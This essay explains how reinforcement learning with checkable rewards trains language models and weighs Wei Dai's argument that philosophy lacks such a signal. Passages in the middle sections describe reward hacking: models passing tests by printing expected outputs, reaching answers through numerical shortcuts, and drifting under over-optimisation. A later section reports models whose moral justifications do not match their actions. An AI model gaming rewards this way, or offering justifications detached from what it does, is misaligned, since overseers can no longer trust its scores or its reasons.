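# Training AI to do philosophy when answers cannot be checked as they are in code and mathematics

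## How a checkable reward trains a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. One of the most productive ways to make these models reason better in recent years has been practice, in which the model attempts a great many problems, a second program marks the answers, and the marks guide changes to the model. This works in mathematics, programming and strategic games because a program can mark the answers. Most of philosophy and ethics has no such program. To make a model reason better about whether a promise to a dead friend still binds, for example, developers need some other *training signal*, which is any information they use to change a model so that it produces more of some outputs and fewer of others. Understanding how a model learns from answers that can be checked helps in judging the alternatives.

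The *ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the model and its grader. A *verifier* tests an answer against the ground truth or a formal rule, and the score it returns is a *checkable reward*. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### From prediction to practice

Training begins with pretraining. Developers run trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no tendency to produce good answers rather than bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the training objective, which reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality.

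Developers can then have the model imitate solutions that people have written out. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek gave two reasons for not relying on imitation. It caps the model at the level of its examples, and written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a learner most needs to see. So they trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no imitation stage at all. After pretraining it improved by reinforcement learning alone, in a loop that runs roughly like this:

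1. The training program picks a question and has the model write several answers to it. Each answer is a stretch of reasoning that ends in a final result, and because the model picks its tokens partly by chance, the answers differ.
2. The verifier compares each final result with the ground truth and returns a score, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The program works out how far each score lies above or below the average for that question.
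4. It changes the weights so that the above-average answers become likelier and the below-average ones less likely, and goes on to the next question.

DeepSeek generated 16 answers to each question and used 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers over 10,400 steps. For mathematics problems, the verifier read the final result from a fixed place, such as a box, and compared it with the answer key. For programming problems, it ran the code against a set of test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to answers that kept their reasoning between designated tags, so neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

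### One question, eight attempts

The comparison in step 3 follows a formula from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, then the *advantage* of that attempt is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean, which here is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The three pushes up and the five pushes down add up to zero. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it averages the squared distances. The standard deviation is then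 0.518 and the advantages are +1.21 and −0.72. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

When a share $p$ of the attempts is correct, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct attempt and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. For groups of eight that gives:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
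|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer seven times as strongly when the model succeeds on only one of eight attempts at a question as when it succeeds on seven of eight.

For every token in an answer, the training program computes how to shift the weights to make that token more likely in its context. It multiplies each shift by the answer's advantage, which reverses the shift if the advantage is negative, and adds up the results. GRPO also limits how far the model changes. It stops crediting a change once a token's probability has moved outside a set range, and it applies a penalty when the model drifts far from an earlier copy of itself.

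All the tokens in an answer share one advantage. If an attempt reaches the right number because two blunders happened to cancel out, the formula strengthens the blunders as much as the sound steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces this problem, known as credit assignment, to the score arriving only at the end. In mathematics, training on millions of attempts should correct much of the error, since blunders seldom lead to right answers. That correction is less reliable in subjects where bad reasoning can easily reach the right answer.

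### When all the attempts agree

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator are both zero. Programs commonly add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes every advantage 0. The model then learns nothing from comparing the attempts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these cases "silent groups".

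On hard questions silence is the normal outcome. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) deals with this by throwing out unanimous groups and sampling further questions until the batch contains only mixed ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the technique for mathematics but warns that the discarded questions still cost computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts a number on the cost of the closely related practice of repeating one question until it has produced at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of attempts is

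$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

which is 3 when the model succeeds half the time, about 10 when it succeeds one time in ten, and 100 when it succeeds one time in a hundred. The cost climbs in the same way as the model approaches perfection.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In the *DAPO* experiments, the model reached the same performance sooner with the extra sampling, partly because a few very long answers take up most of the generation time anyway. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* objects that such results count only the steps in which the model learned, and that the number of sampling steps can be five times as high. Both claims can be true, because the first is about elapsed time and the second is about the number of answers generated.

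A model can still learn from a group of answers that all receive the same score if each answer is scored against a fixed standard instead of the group's mean. Wang and colleagues describe another method, which switches to imitating a worked solution whenever the model's success rate on a question is too low. On its own, though, the loop only strengthens what the model already does some of the time. The DeepSeek researchers acknowledged that this was true of their result. Their model's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, enough for it to produce plausible answers from which reinforcement learning could pick the good ones.

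### Games and code

In a board game, the rules can supply the reward without an answer key. The classic example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It began with the rules and played against itself. The rules determined who won each game, and training adjusted the program's neural network to predict results better and to favour the moves its search had found strong. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, notes that one architecture mastered all three games this way. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from a database of games because nobody had managed to write rules of thumb that worked for Go.

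AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, while examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that, under the match conditions, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won because it had learned which positions were worth examining.

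Self-play also avoids the problem of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, which give the model no training signal. A model playing an opponent of equal strength wins some games and loses others. The opponent improves whenever the model does, so the difficulty rises without anyone having to write harder problems.

Programming allows something similar, because a computer can run a program to find its output. In a method called Absolute Zero, which Wang and colleagues summarise, one model both sets the tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The method hides one of the three, and the model must predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that turns the input into the output. A code executor confirms that the task is valid and checks the solution. The method uses the solver's success rate to estimate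 whether a task is the right difficulty to learn from.

More often people write the tests. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, describes this as research done in advance. Checking a stranger's code by reading it is slow, but once somebody has written test cases that cover the problem well, any number of solutions can be checked quickly. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition.

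### Four properties of a reward that works

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five parts: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. The last is dispensable because, as Wei notes, averaging right-or-wrong scores over many examples produces a graded measure. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a similar list, on which a model can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Together, the remaining conditions require the reward to be accurate, quick to compute, plentiful, and hard to satisfy without doing the task.

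An error in the answer key can train a model toward a wrong answer and away from the right one. Suppose the key to a problem is wrong, three of eight attempts reach the true answer, and one makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. The mistaken attempt gets +2.65 and the three correct ones get −0.38 each. If no attempt matches the faulty key, all eight get the same score and the model learns nothing from them, so the only harm is wasted computation. Scattered errors are therefore less dangerous than errors that the model is likely to share with whoever wrote the key.

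Checks have to be quick for a training run as large as DeepSeek's. A human marker who spent ten minutes on each of its 5.3 million answers would need more than 400 working years. Even automatic checks can be too slow. The DeepSeek researchers made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating one attempt takes a long time. They said this limited training was why DeepSeek-R1 was hardly better at such work than the model before it.

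Training needs a constant supply of new questions, because a question that the model always answers correctly no longer provides a training signal. In the *DAPO* experiments, the share of such questions kept rising during training. Games and programming tasks that the model sets for itself generate new questions automatically. Competition mathematics needs people to write new problems, or some way of generating them.

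The last property is that the reward should be hard to get without doing good work. A model can sometimes get it by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in a thousand tries, compared with half the time on a question with two options. The larger problem is that if something other than good work raises the score, training tends to find it. Researchers call this reward hacking. To avoid it, DeepSeek trained on reasoning tasks without *reward models*, which are models trained on human or AI judgments to predict how highly an answer would be rated. In a later model, the company did use them for general helpfulness, which no rule can check, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because longer training against them seemed to lead to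 reward hacking.

Wei's requirement that the score track quality closely is not quite enough to prevent this, because a score may track quality very well across the answers a model gives before training and stop doing so afterwards. Pan and colleagues explain that reward models are prone to this because, as training proceeds, the model's text becomes less and less like the text used to build the reward model, which then has to extrapolate. *Over-optimisation* means training so hard against an imperfect reward that the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Comparison with a correct answer key stays accurate throughout training, since the right number is the same however strange the text before it.

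### How large the gains have been

DeepSeek-R1-Zero remains a clean demonstration because so little else changed during the run. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average of the human contestants. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer during training, and it began to stop, question a step and try another approach, though the reward did not specify this behavior. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers, since accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the length limit late in the run. The gains were also largely confined to the kinds of tasks the reward measured. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did less well at writing and general questions.

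FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically by spending some weeks on a small piece of research and then condensing the result into a question that a program can mark. When the set came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. That score would match 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

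The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. But scores had already risen considerably before then, with GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, reaching 38% on the old version. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, but this does not appear to have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not.

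It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to checkable rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not separate their effects. The DeepSeek run is better evidence of the effect of the reward alone.

### Wrong keys and loopholes

Verifiers in mathematics and programming can fail too. A program that just prints the expected outputs will pass its tests if the tests are few and the model can find out what they are. In mathematics, checking only the final answer cannot distinguish a proof from a well-supported hunch. When Tier 4 was new, models had solved only three of its problems across all attempts, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had found numerical shortcuts.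 He said GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own, but the verifier would also have given full marks to a shortcut that reached the same answer.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two found in January 2026. One was a fault in the grading program, which meant Epoch had to re-mark solutions that models had already submitted. The other was an error in a problem. A revision in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected during testing. Epoch then used two AI models to find suspect problems and had mathematicians check each one. The mathematicians could settle each case by reworking the problem, because a mathematical problem has a right answer whether or not the key contains it.

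## The argument that philosophy lacks such a signal

Nobody can settle whether a promise to a dead friend is still binding the way a mathematician can settle a disputed answer. Wei Dai infers from this difference that AI may become good at building technology well before it becomes good at philosophy. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has long written about AI safety, decision theory and *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how, if at all, it makes progress. Forethought, a research group, interviewed him in June 2026, partly about whether this lag is inevitable.

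Pieced together from his posts and comments, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI makes fast progress in a field only if developers have a great deal of good training data, or feedback that is cheap, fast and accurate.
2. Philosophy has neither.
3. No substitute signal is good enough.
4. Skill that a model gains in other fields does not carry over to philosophy far enough to make up the difference.
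5. So for some time AI will be worse at philosophy than at technology and persuasion.

Dai has stated the first two steps and the conclusion in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He presents the conclusion only as a possibility and adds another cause, people's poor understanding of metaphilosophy. That cause belongs with premise 2, because if people could say exactly what makes philosophical reasoning good, they could write a program to test for it. Premises 3 and 4 are needed because the lack of an answer key would do little harm if some other signal worked, or if practice in mathematics made a model good at philosophy.

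Persuasion appears in the conclusion because it has the feedback that philosophy lacks. A reader's rating shows within seconds whether they liked an argument, while its soundness may stay in dispute for centuries. Dai worries that AI systems that are better at persuasion than at philosophy could slow philosophy down in absolute terms, by convincing people of plausible errors or assuring them that their own bad ideas are good. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, which would raise the stakes further.

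The signals proposed for philosophy bear on different premises of the argument. Expert judgment and agreement among a model's own answers bear on premise 3, since each would stand in for the missing answer key. The use of expert judgment rests partly on the idea that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it, so that idea bears on premise 3 too. Formal proof bears on premise 2, because a proof checker is fast, accurate and takes little compute, though it only works on the parts of philosophy that people can translate into symbols. Later generations' verdicts on moral questions also bear on premise 2, because they may be accurate but can arrive a century late. Methods from fields with checkable answers bear on premise 4. Human philosophers may be a counterexample to premise 1, since they learn their subject without an answer key and from far less text than a model reads.

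### The comparison with badly drawn hands

Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, illustrated the worry with an obvious fault of image generators at the time. They produced good landscapes but gave people four or six fingers, or two thumbs on one hand. Dai collected several explanations. A hand can take a huge number of poses and grip objects in many ways, and any one picture shows only part of it. Most hands in the training images were tiny and blurred. They also filled so little of the images that training did little to make a model devote capacity to them, even though viewers care about fingers far more than their area would suggest.

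He then went through the factors that made hands hard, and those that made the problem solvable in the end, and asked which of them hold for philosophy:

| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples are scarce in the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Much of the material with that label is unhelpful | Yes | Yes |
| The subject makes up a small share of the data | Yes | Yes |
| People can quickly produce more good examples | Yes | No |
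| People have an explicit grasp of the principles | Yes | No |
| People can easily see whether the output is improving | Yes | No |

The remedies come from the last three rows. Developers short of pictures of hands can photograph more hands. They can also build knowledge of anatomy into software, and one technique of the day ran each finished image through a second program that rebuilt the hands as compact three-dimensional objects. Any viewer can check the result by counting the fingers. Users could also avoid the problem by telling the generator to leave hands out, which produced fewer hands and, oddly, better ones. A philosophical model that avoided hard questions would look better in the same way, but it would be no more useful to someone who needed an answer.

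One commenter suggested that the landscapes might be just as wrong as the hands, and that people simply notice errors in hands more. Dai answered that a human artist able to paint such landscapes would never get the number of fingers wrong, so the models' abilities were lopsided compared with a person's. But the objection suggests a problem for philosophy, because a reader may overlook a bad step in an argument about personal identity as easily as a misplaced shadow on a hillside, and developers do not fix faults that nobody reports.

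AI-generated hands have since improved a great deal, as Dai noted in a later comment. He added that the same models, the leading ones of early 2025, still could not count fingers. When shown a picture with eight fingers, three of them answered ten and one answered twelve.

The improvement supports what Dai had said about hands, which he never thought were a deep problem. Its implications for philosophy depend on how it happened, which Dai does not explain in his comment. If developers fixed hands by collecting pictures of them and rewarding well-formed ones, philosophy should continue to lag, because it has no such remedies. If hands got better mainly because image models got better at everything, those remedies mattered less than Dai supposed, and philosophy might improve along with other abilities. The history gives some support to each explanation. Another commenter traced the complaint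 back to a 2018 image generator and had helped build a dataset of hands in 2020. In 2024 the commenter was still surprised by how unwilling developers seemed to do the same. The problem therefore lasted for years while an obvious remedy went largely unused. The comparison illustrates premise 2 well, but it is weak evidence for the conclusion.

### What a learned evaluator leaves out

Feedback on arguments might seem easy to manufacture. Developers could train a reward model on people's verdicts on a great many arguments. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains why he thinks this would capture only part of what philosophers do. On his account, philosophy is how people deal with questions that they have no established method for answering, and from the outside it looks like a slow debate, possibly an endless one. He divides the reasoning that goes on inside it into three parts:

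- **A.** Propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **B.** Evaluate the ones already proposed.
- **C.** In the light of everything considered so far, update some hidden state that changes how one does A and B.

Suppose a philosopher is thinking about the promise to the dead friend. She proposes that a promise binds only as long as the other person could release you from it, so a promise to the dead binds nobody (A). She finds this plausible (B). Then she realizes that the same reasoning would let a family ignore a dying parent's last wishes, and she becomes warier of every argument that makes an obligation depend on what the other party is able to do (C). From now on she will think of different arguments and judge old ones differently. Her published paper will contain the argument and the objection, but not this change in how she thinks.

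In symbols (which are not Dai's), let $h_t$ be the hidden state after $t$ rounds, $a_t$ the argument proposed in the next round and $v_t$ the verdict on it. Then

$$a_t \sim A(h_t), \qquad v_t = B(a_t, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = C(h_t, a_t, v_t)$$

Books, articles and ratings show $a$ and $v$ but never $h$. A reward model trained on them learns to predict the verdicts people gave in whatever states they were in at the time. Developers can then search for the arguments that the model scores highest, but that search uses a snapshot of B and leaves out A and C. Dai grants that this could work out well but sees no reason to be confident that it will, especially in the long run. He doubts that machine learning can recover A, because there are too few examples to learn from, or C, because nobody can observe it.

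In the loop that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model does A, the verifier does B, and the weight updates do half of C, since they change what the model proposes but not the verifier. In Dai's picture, the evaluator has to change too. The philosopher in the example comes to judge arguments by a standard she did not have at the start, and a reward model trained on her earlier verdicts would keep rewarding what she has learned to distrust. Developers could retrain the reward model on new verdicts, but then humans would be doing the philosophical learning, at human speed, and the model would learn from them afterwards.

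Part A looks more feasible than it did in 2019 because language models can now write arguments and counterarguments on request, but choosing among them is harder. In his later comments, Dai describes the arguments on a question as a tree that grows exponentially, and nobody knows how far it must be expanded before the question is settled. With three replies to every argument, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049 arguments. Philosophers use judgment to decide which branches to follow, and Dai worries that models will lack this judgment while growing the tree too large for any human to read.

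A more hopeful commenter on the 2019 post proposed that researchers could build a series of successively better models of philosophical reasoning. They could gain confidence if the models came to accept one another's answers and those of humans reasoning under protected conditions. Dai replied that the models might fail on whole classes of problem that nobody had thought to test because nobody knew they existed.

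### How much good philosophy there is to learn from

Premise 2 makes a claim about data and a claim about feedback, and the claim about data is the weaker one. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a free reference work by academic specialists, has fewer than 2,000 entries. At 10,000 words each, they would total about 20 million words, or 27 million tokens, which is fewer than three parts per million of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Adding a million journal articles of 8,000 words each would raise the share to about 0.1 per cent. These rough figures support Dai's claim about proportion.

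Those million articles are a large amount of text in absolute terms. A philosopher who read 200 articles a year for 40 years would read 64 million words, less than a hundredth of the total. If people can become good philosophers on so little reading, a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation for a model's weakness. Questions are not in short supply either. DeepSeek's run drew questions about 330,000 times, and philosophers could write that many if somebody paid them to, but they could not write the answer key.

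A philosophy article also leaves out even more of the thinking behind it than a written solution in mathematics does, since its author may have abandoned a dozen versions of the argument over several years. Recording philosophers at work would capture some of that thinking, though slowly and at some expense.

Another commenter on Dai's 2024 post asked him what "no good data" means. It could mean that good examples exist and people can recognise them, but that finding and sorting them takes work. Or it could mean that people cannot tell good philosophy from bad, so sorting would not help. Dai answered that he was unsure and gave some weight to both. If good examples are merely hard to find, premise 2 describes a problem that somebody could solve by funding the work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* wondered about fine-tuning a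 model on Derek Parfit, David Lewis and the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, which would cost little to try. But if nobody can say which examples are good, this fine-tuning only teaches the model to write like the people its developers admire.

Another commenter on that copy, who had studied some philosophy, gave a reason to fear the second. Someone trained in analytic philosophy, which prizes explicit argument, would reject an answer in the manner of Jacques Derrida as bad philosophy. A committed phenomenologist, whose tradition starts by describing experience, would say the same of a tidy answer about evidence and logic. The two share no standard for a successful answer that could settle the disagreement. Dai agreed that this was hard. His partial plan was to work out what each tradition is doing, probably with analytic methods, and decide from there. Failing that, he guessed, AI developers would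 filter the data by their own taste in philosophy, and everyone else would have to hope for the best.

The truth probably lies between the two readings. Philosophers of both traditions can spot an equivocation or a misquotation, and most can tell a careful paper from a careless one. Applying those standards would filter out many bad papers, but it would not help choose between two careful papers that reach opposite conclusions. There are also more papers to sort, since journals now receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, as Strohmaier (2026) observes in *AI for Philosophy*.

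### Would anyone notice a bad philosopher?

The most probing objections to Dai came from a commenter who asked why philosophical competence should need special attention. The commenter argued that models could learn it from the existing literature, with human evaluation to correct them, and that people would notice if this failed. People would not willingly give power to an AI they knew was bad at philosophy, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter accepted that people may be unable to tell good philosophy from philosophy that only looks good, but argued that the same is true of economic policy, so researchers would do better to work on the general problem of rewarding what is good over what looks good.

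In a brief direct reply, Dai wrote that societies can probably recover from bad economic policies, but that some philosophical mistakes may be permanent, for example if people gain the power to lock in their present values and use it to prove their loyalty to a religion or an ideology. He also expected AI systems to become skilled at persuasion before people had any defence against bad but persuasive arguments. He answered many of the other questions by saying that he was uncertain, and that "uncertainty leaves a lot of room for risk". These points are reasons to think the problem would be serious if it existed, but they do little to show that literature and human feedback will fail. Dai relies on the three-part model for that claim.

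In early 2024, in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he gave a better answer to the question of whether people would notice. He said AIs were then so bad at philosophy that almost nobody trusted them with it. The danger would come if they seemed to improve faster than they really did, because many more people would trust them and would be hard to talk out of it.

Opinion did shift quickly. In December 2024, Daily Nous published *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic*, a title taken from Rebecca Lowe, who has a doctorate in philosophy and was describing her conversations with OpenAI's model o1. In 2026, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, ranked the models of that time above most undergraduates but below doctoral students. The later writer rated newer models lower, which doesn't show who was wrong but suggests that a shortfall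 in philosophy is much harder to see than a sixth finger in a generated image.

A small study also suggests this. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that researchers followed 16 philosophy scholars over three years, asking them to assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions and interviewing them about AI. As the scholars came to recognise the models' formal competence, they narrowed what they would count as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to see past fluent prose, or they may have changed the standard so that the models would still fall short. A sample of 16 is too small to decide between these explanations. Either way, the scholars' standard changed while they were applying it, so anyone who claims that people would notice incompetence has to specify the standard.

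Bentham's Bulldog makes a different case for optimism. People know many things that no one can verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. Evolution selected for reproduction rather than for true beliefs about such matters. General reasoning evolved because it helped people reproduce, and philosophical ability came with it. AI developers could aim at philosophical ability much more directly. If the analogy between evolution and AI training holds, it counts against premise 4, and perhaps against premise 1 too. Its weak point is the step from easy cases to contested ones. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability that divides philosophers, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another example. Bentham's Bulldog also gives odds of only about 60% that an AI able to answer the major questions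 of morality correctly is possible even in principle.

He and Dai agree that philosophy has the advantage of needing no laboratory. AI scientists may have to wait for experiments to finish, while AI philosophers can carry on thinking. Dai concedes that AI might therefore speed up philosophy more than science. But scientists also learn from those experiments when they are wrong, and doing without them speeds up bad philosophical methods as well as good ones.

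### Who would pay for it

AI's lag in philosophy may come partly from a lack of effort, which would be easier to fix than the lack of any possible signal. Companies have a clear reason to train models to write working code, since customers pay for it and complain when it breaks. They had a similar reason to improve the hands in AI-generated images. One of Dai's commenters recalled that bad hands had probably become the biggest single reason for rejecting or editing an image. Companies don't lose sales over a mistaken theory of personal identity. In January 2024 Dai remarked that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on its philosophical reasoning.

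Will Aldred, replying to Dai on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered the problem as a career choice. He knew of no research agenda that broke it into parts, and of no place for it in the training programmes that bring junior researchers into AI safety. He wrote that money and status drew promising people towards experimental work on getting models to do what their users intend. Dai suggested that funders could support the area, that researchers could try fine-tuning a model for philosophical reasoning, and that someone could devise a benchmark that is hard to game.

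Some researchers think the commercial incentive is stronger than this. One of them, citing six years of surveys and interviews with executives, told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that training and investment "driven" by philosophy directly affect the economic returns from AI. The philosophical questions mentioned in that interview concern purpose, accuracy and alignment with human values. A firm can profit from being clear about what its AI is for without needing a model that reasons well about other philosophical questions, such as whether the dead have interests.

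More money and effort have gone into this area since 2024. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reports that the foundation Good Ventures donated $5.3 million for a research group at the London School of Economics, which will study the largest challenges that advanced AI raises, along with foundational questions about value and rational choice. The donation pays for human philosophers rather than for training models, though their work could help to show what good reasoning on these questions looks like. Strohmaier, who works in both AI and philosophy at the University of Cambridge, predicts that philosophy as a whole will become capital-intensive, with AI systems driving a significant portion of the research.

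*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing, at first for philosophical questions about AI research. It divides a question into tasks for AI, such as studying sources, developing arguments and examining objections, and keeps the results so that later inquiries can build on them or challenge them. Each recorded argument lists its premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion, and objections can target that claim separately. Lean, a proof checker, tests the arguments that the system has formalized. For other arguments, Pensatura has tools for assessing probabilities, but the quality of those assessments depends on judgments that no proof checker can make.

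## What a reward for philosophy would have to track

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. For arguments that nobody has formalized, somebody has to decide what a high score should mean. It could track at least four things:

- truth: the conclusion is correct;
- quality of reasoning: the reasons given support the conclusion, and the author has dealt with the serious objections;
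- agreement: the conclusion matches what some group believes, such as professional philosophers or the public;
- plausibility: a reader comes away thinking that the answer is probably right.

### Does a dog feel pain?

In the seventeenth century, many followers of René Descartes held that animals were machines without feelings. One of them, Nicolas Malebranche, argued that animals feel no pain because pain is a punishment for sin, a just God does not punish the innocent, and animals have never sinned. The conclusion follows from the premises, and his readers mostly accepted the theology, but almost everyone today would say that a dog feels pain when someone kicks it.

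Three other arguments are worse. The first is that dogs feel pain because they make a noise when struck, which would also prove that bells feel pain. The second is that dogs cannot feel because they cannot reason, which would also mean that newborn babies cannot feel. The third is that dogs feel pain but cats do not, based on invented details about nerves that the reader cannot check.

| Argument | True conclusion | Well reasoned | Conclusion shared by Descartes's followers | Plausible to one of them |
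|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have not sinned, so they feel no pain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dogs make a noise when struck, so they feel pain | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dogs cannot reason, so they feel no pain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invented anatomy shows that dogs feel pain and cats do not | No | No | No | Yes |

No two columns are the same, so each target would train a different model.

The "yes" for Malebranche's reasoning is disputable, because a grader who rejects his theology might mark him down for relying on it. Bentham's Bulldog wants philosophers to grade AIs on skill and not on whether they reach the grader's own conclusion, but allows that a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as a flat Earth, is evidence of bad reasoning. With that exception, the grader's beliefs can still affect the score. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might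 reason equally well, in which case they would get the same score and training would favour neither.

### Grading the reasoning

Many tests of moral judgment in AI models measure how often a model's verdicts match people's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that such agreement may be weak evidence of how well a model reasons about moral questions.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a test that scores a model's defence of its verdict, not the verdict itself. The researchers drew 200 dilemmas from the part of an existing benchmark in which no action is clearly preferable, since an obvious choice is trivial to justify. They identify the type of argument the model has used and ask the critical questions for that type. For an appeal to an expert, these include whether the person is an expert on the matter and whether other experts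 agree. Following the philosopher Trudy Govier, they score whether an argument's premises are acceptable, are relevant, and give enough grounds for the conclusion. Malebranche would score well on relevance and grounds, but his score for acceptability would depend on whether the grader shared his premises.

A model might also write excellent reasons that had no influence on its answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (producing acceptable answers) and moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model copies the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments. According to UAB, one co-author's university, they think proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale.

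*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found signs of such a gap. The study sorted the explanations of 13 models by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the top two stages, regardless of size or prompt, whereas adults more often reason at the middle stages. In some of the models, the stated justification did not match the action chosen. The study suggests testing models on dilemmas where the lofty-sounding answer conflicts with the logically correct action. A reward based on the explanation alone could widen the gap, since it would reward lofty language whether or not the action matched it.

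### Carlsmith on extending concepts

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, starts from one thing philosophers do, which is to take a concept that people apply easily to ordinary cases and work out how it applies to strange ones. Suppose a philosopher defines knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time and a decent reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to call this knowledge. The philosopher can change the definition or reject the intuition, and may go back and forth many times before the two agree.

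Carlsmith sees the same structure in machine learning, where a model trained on one range of cases has to handle cases outside it. Advanced AIs will have to do this with concepts that people care about, and his main example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts as manipulation, while emotional rhetoric may or may not. An AI that can predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser will face new cases, and it may not be able to ask for guidance because there is no time or the case is too complicated for a human to follow. The AI may also foresee that a human's answer would depend on how it describes the case, and choosing a description would then raise the same question it wanted to ask.

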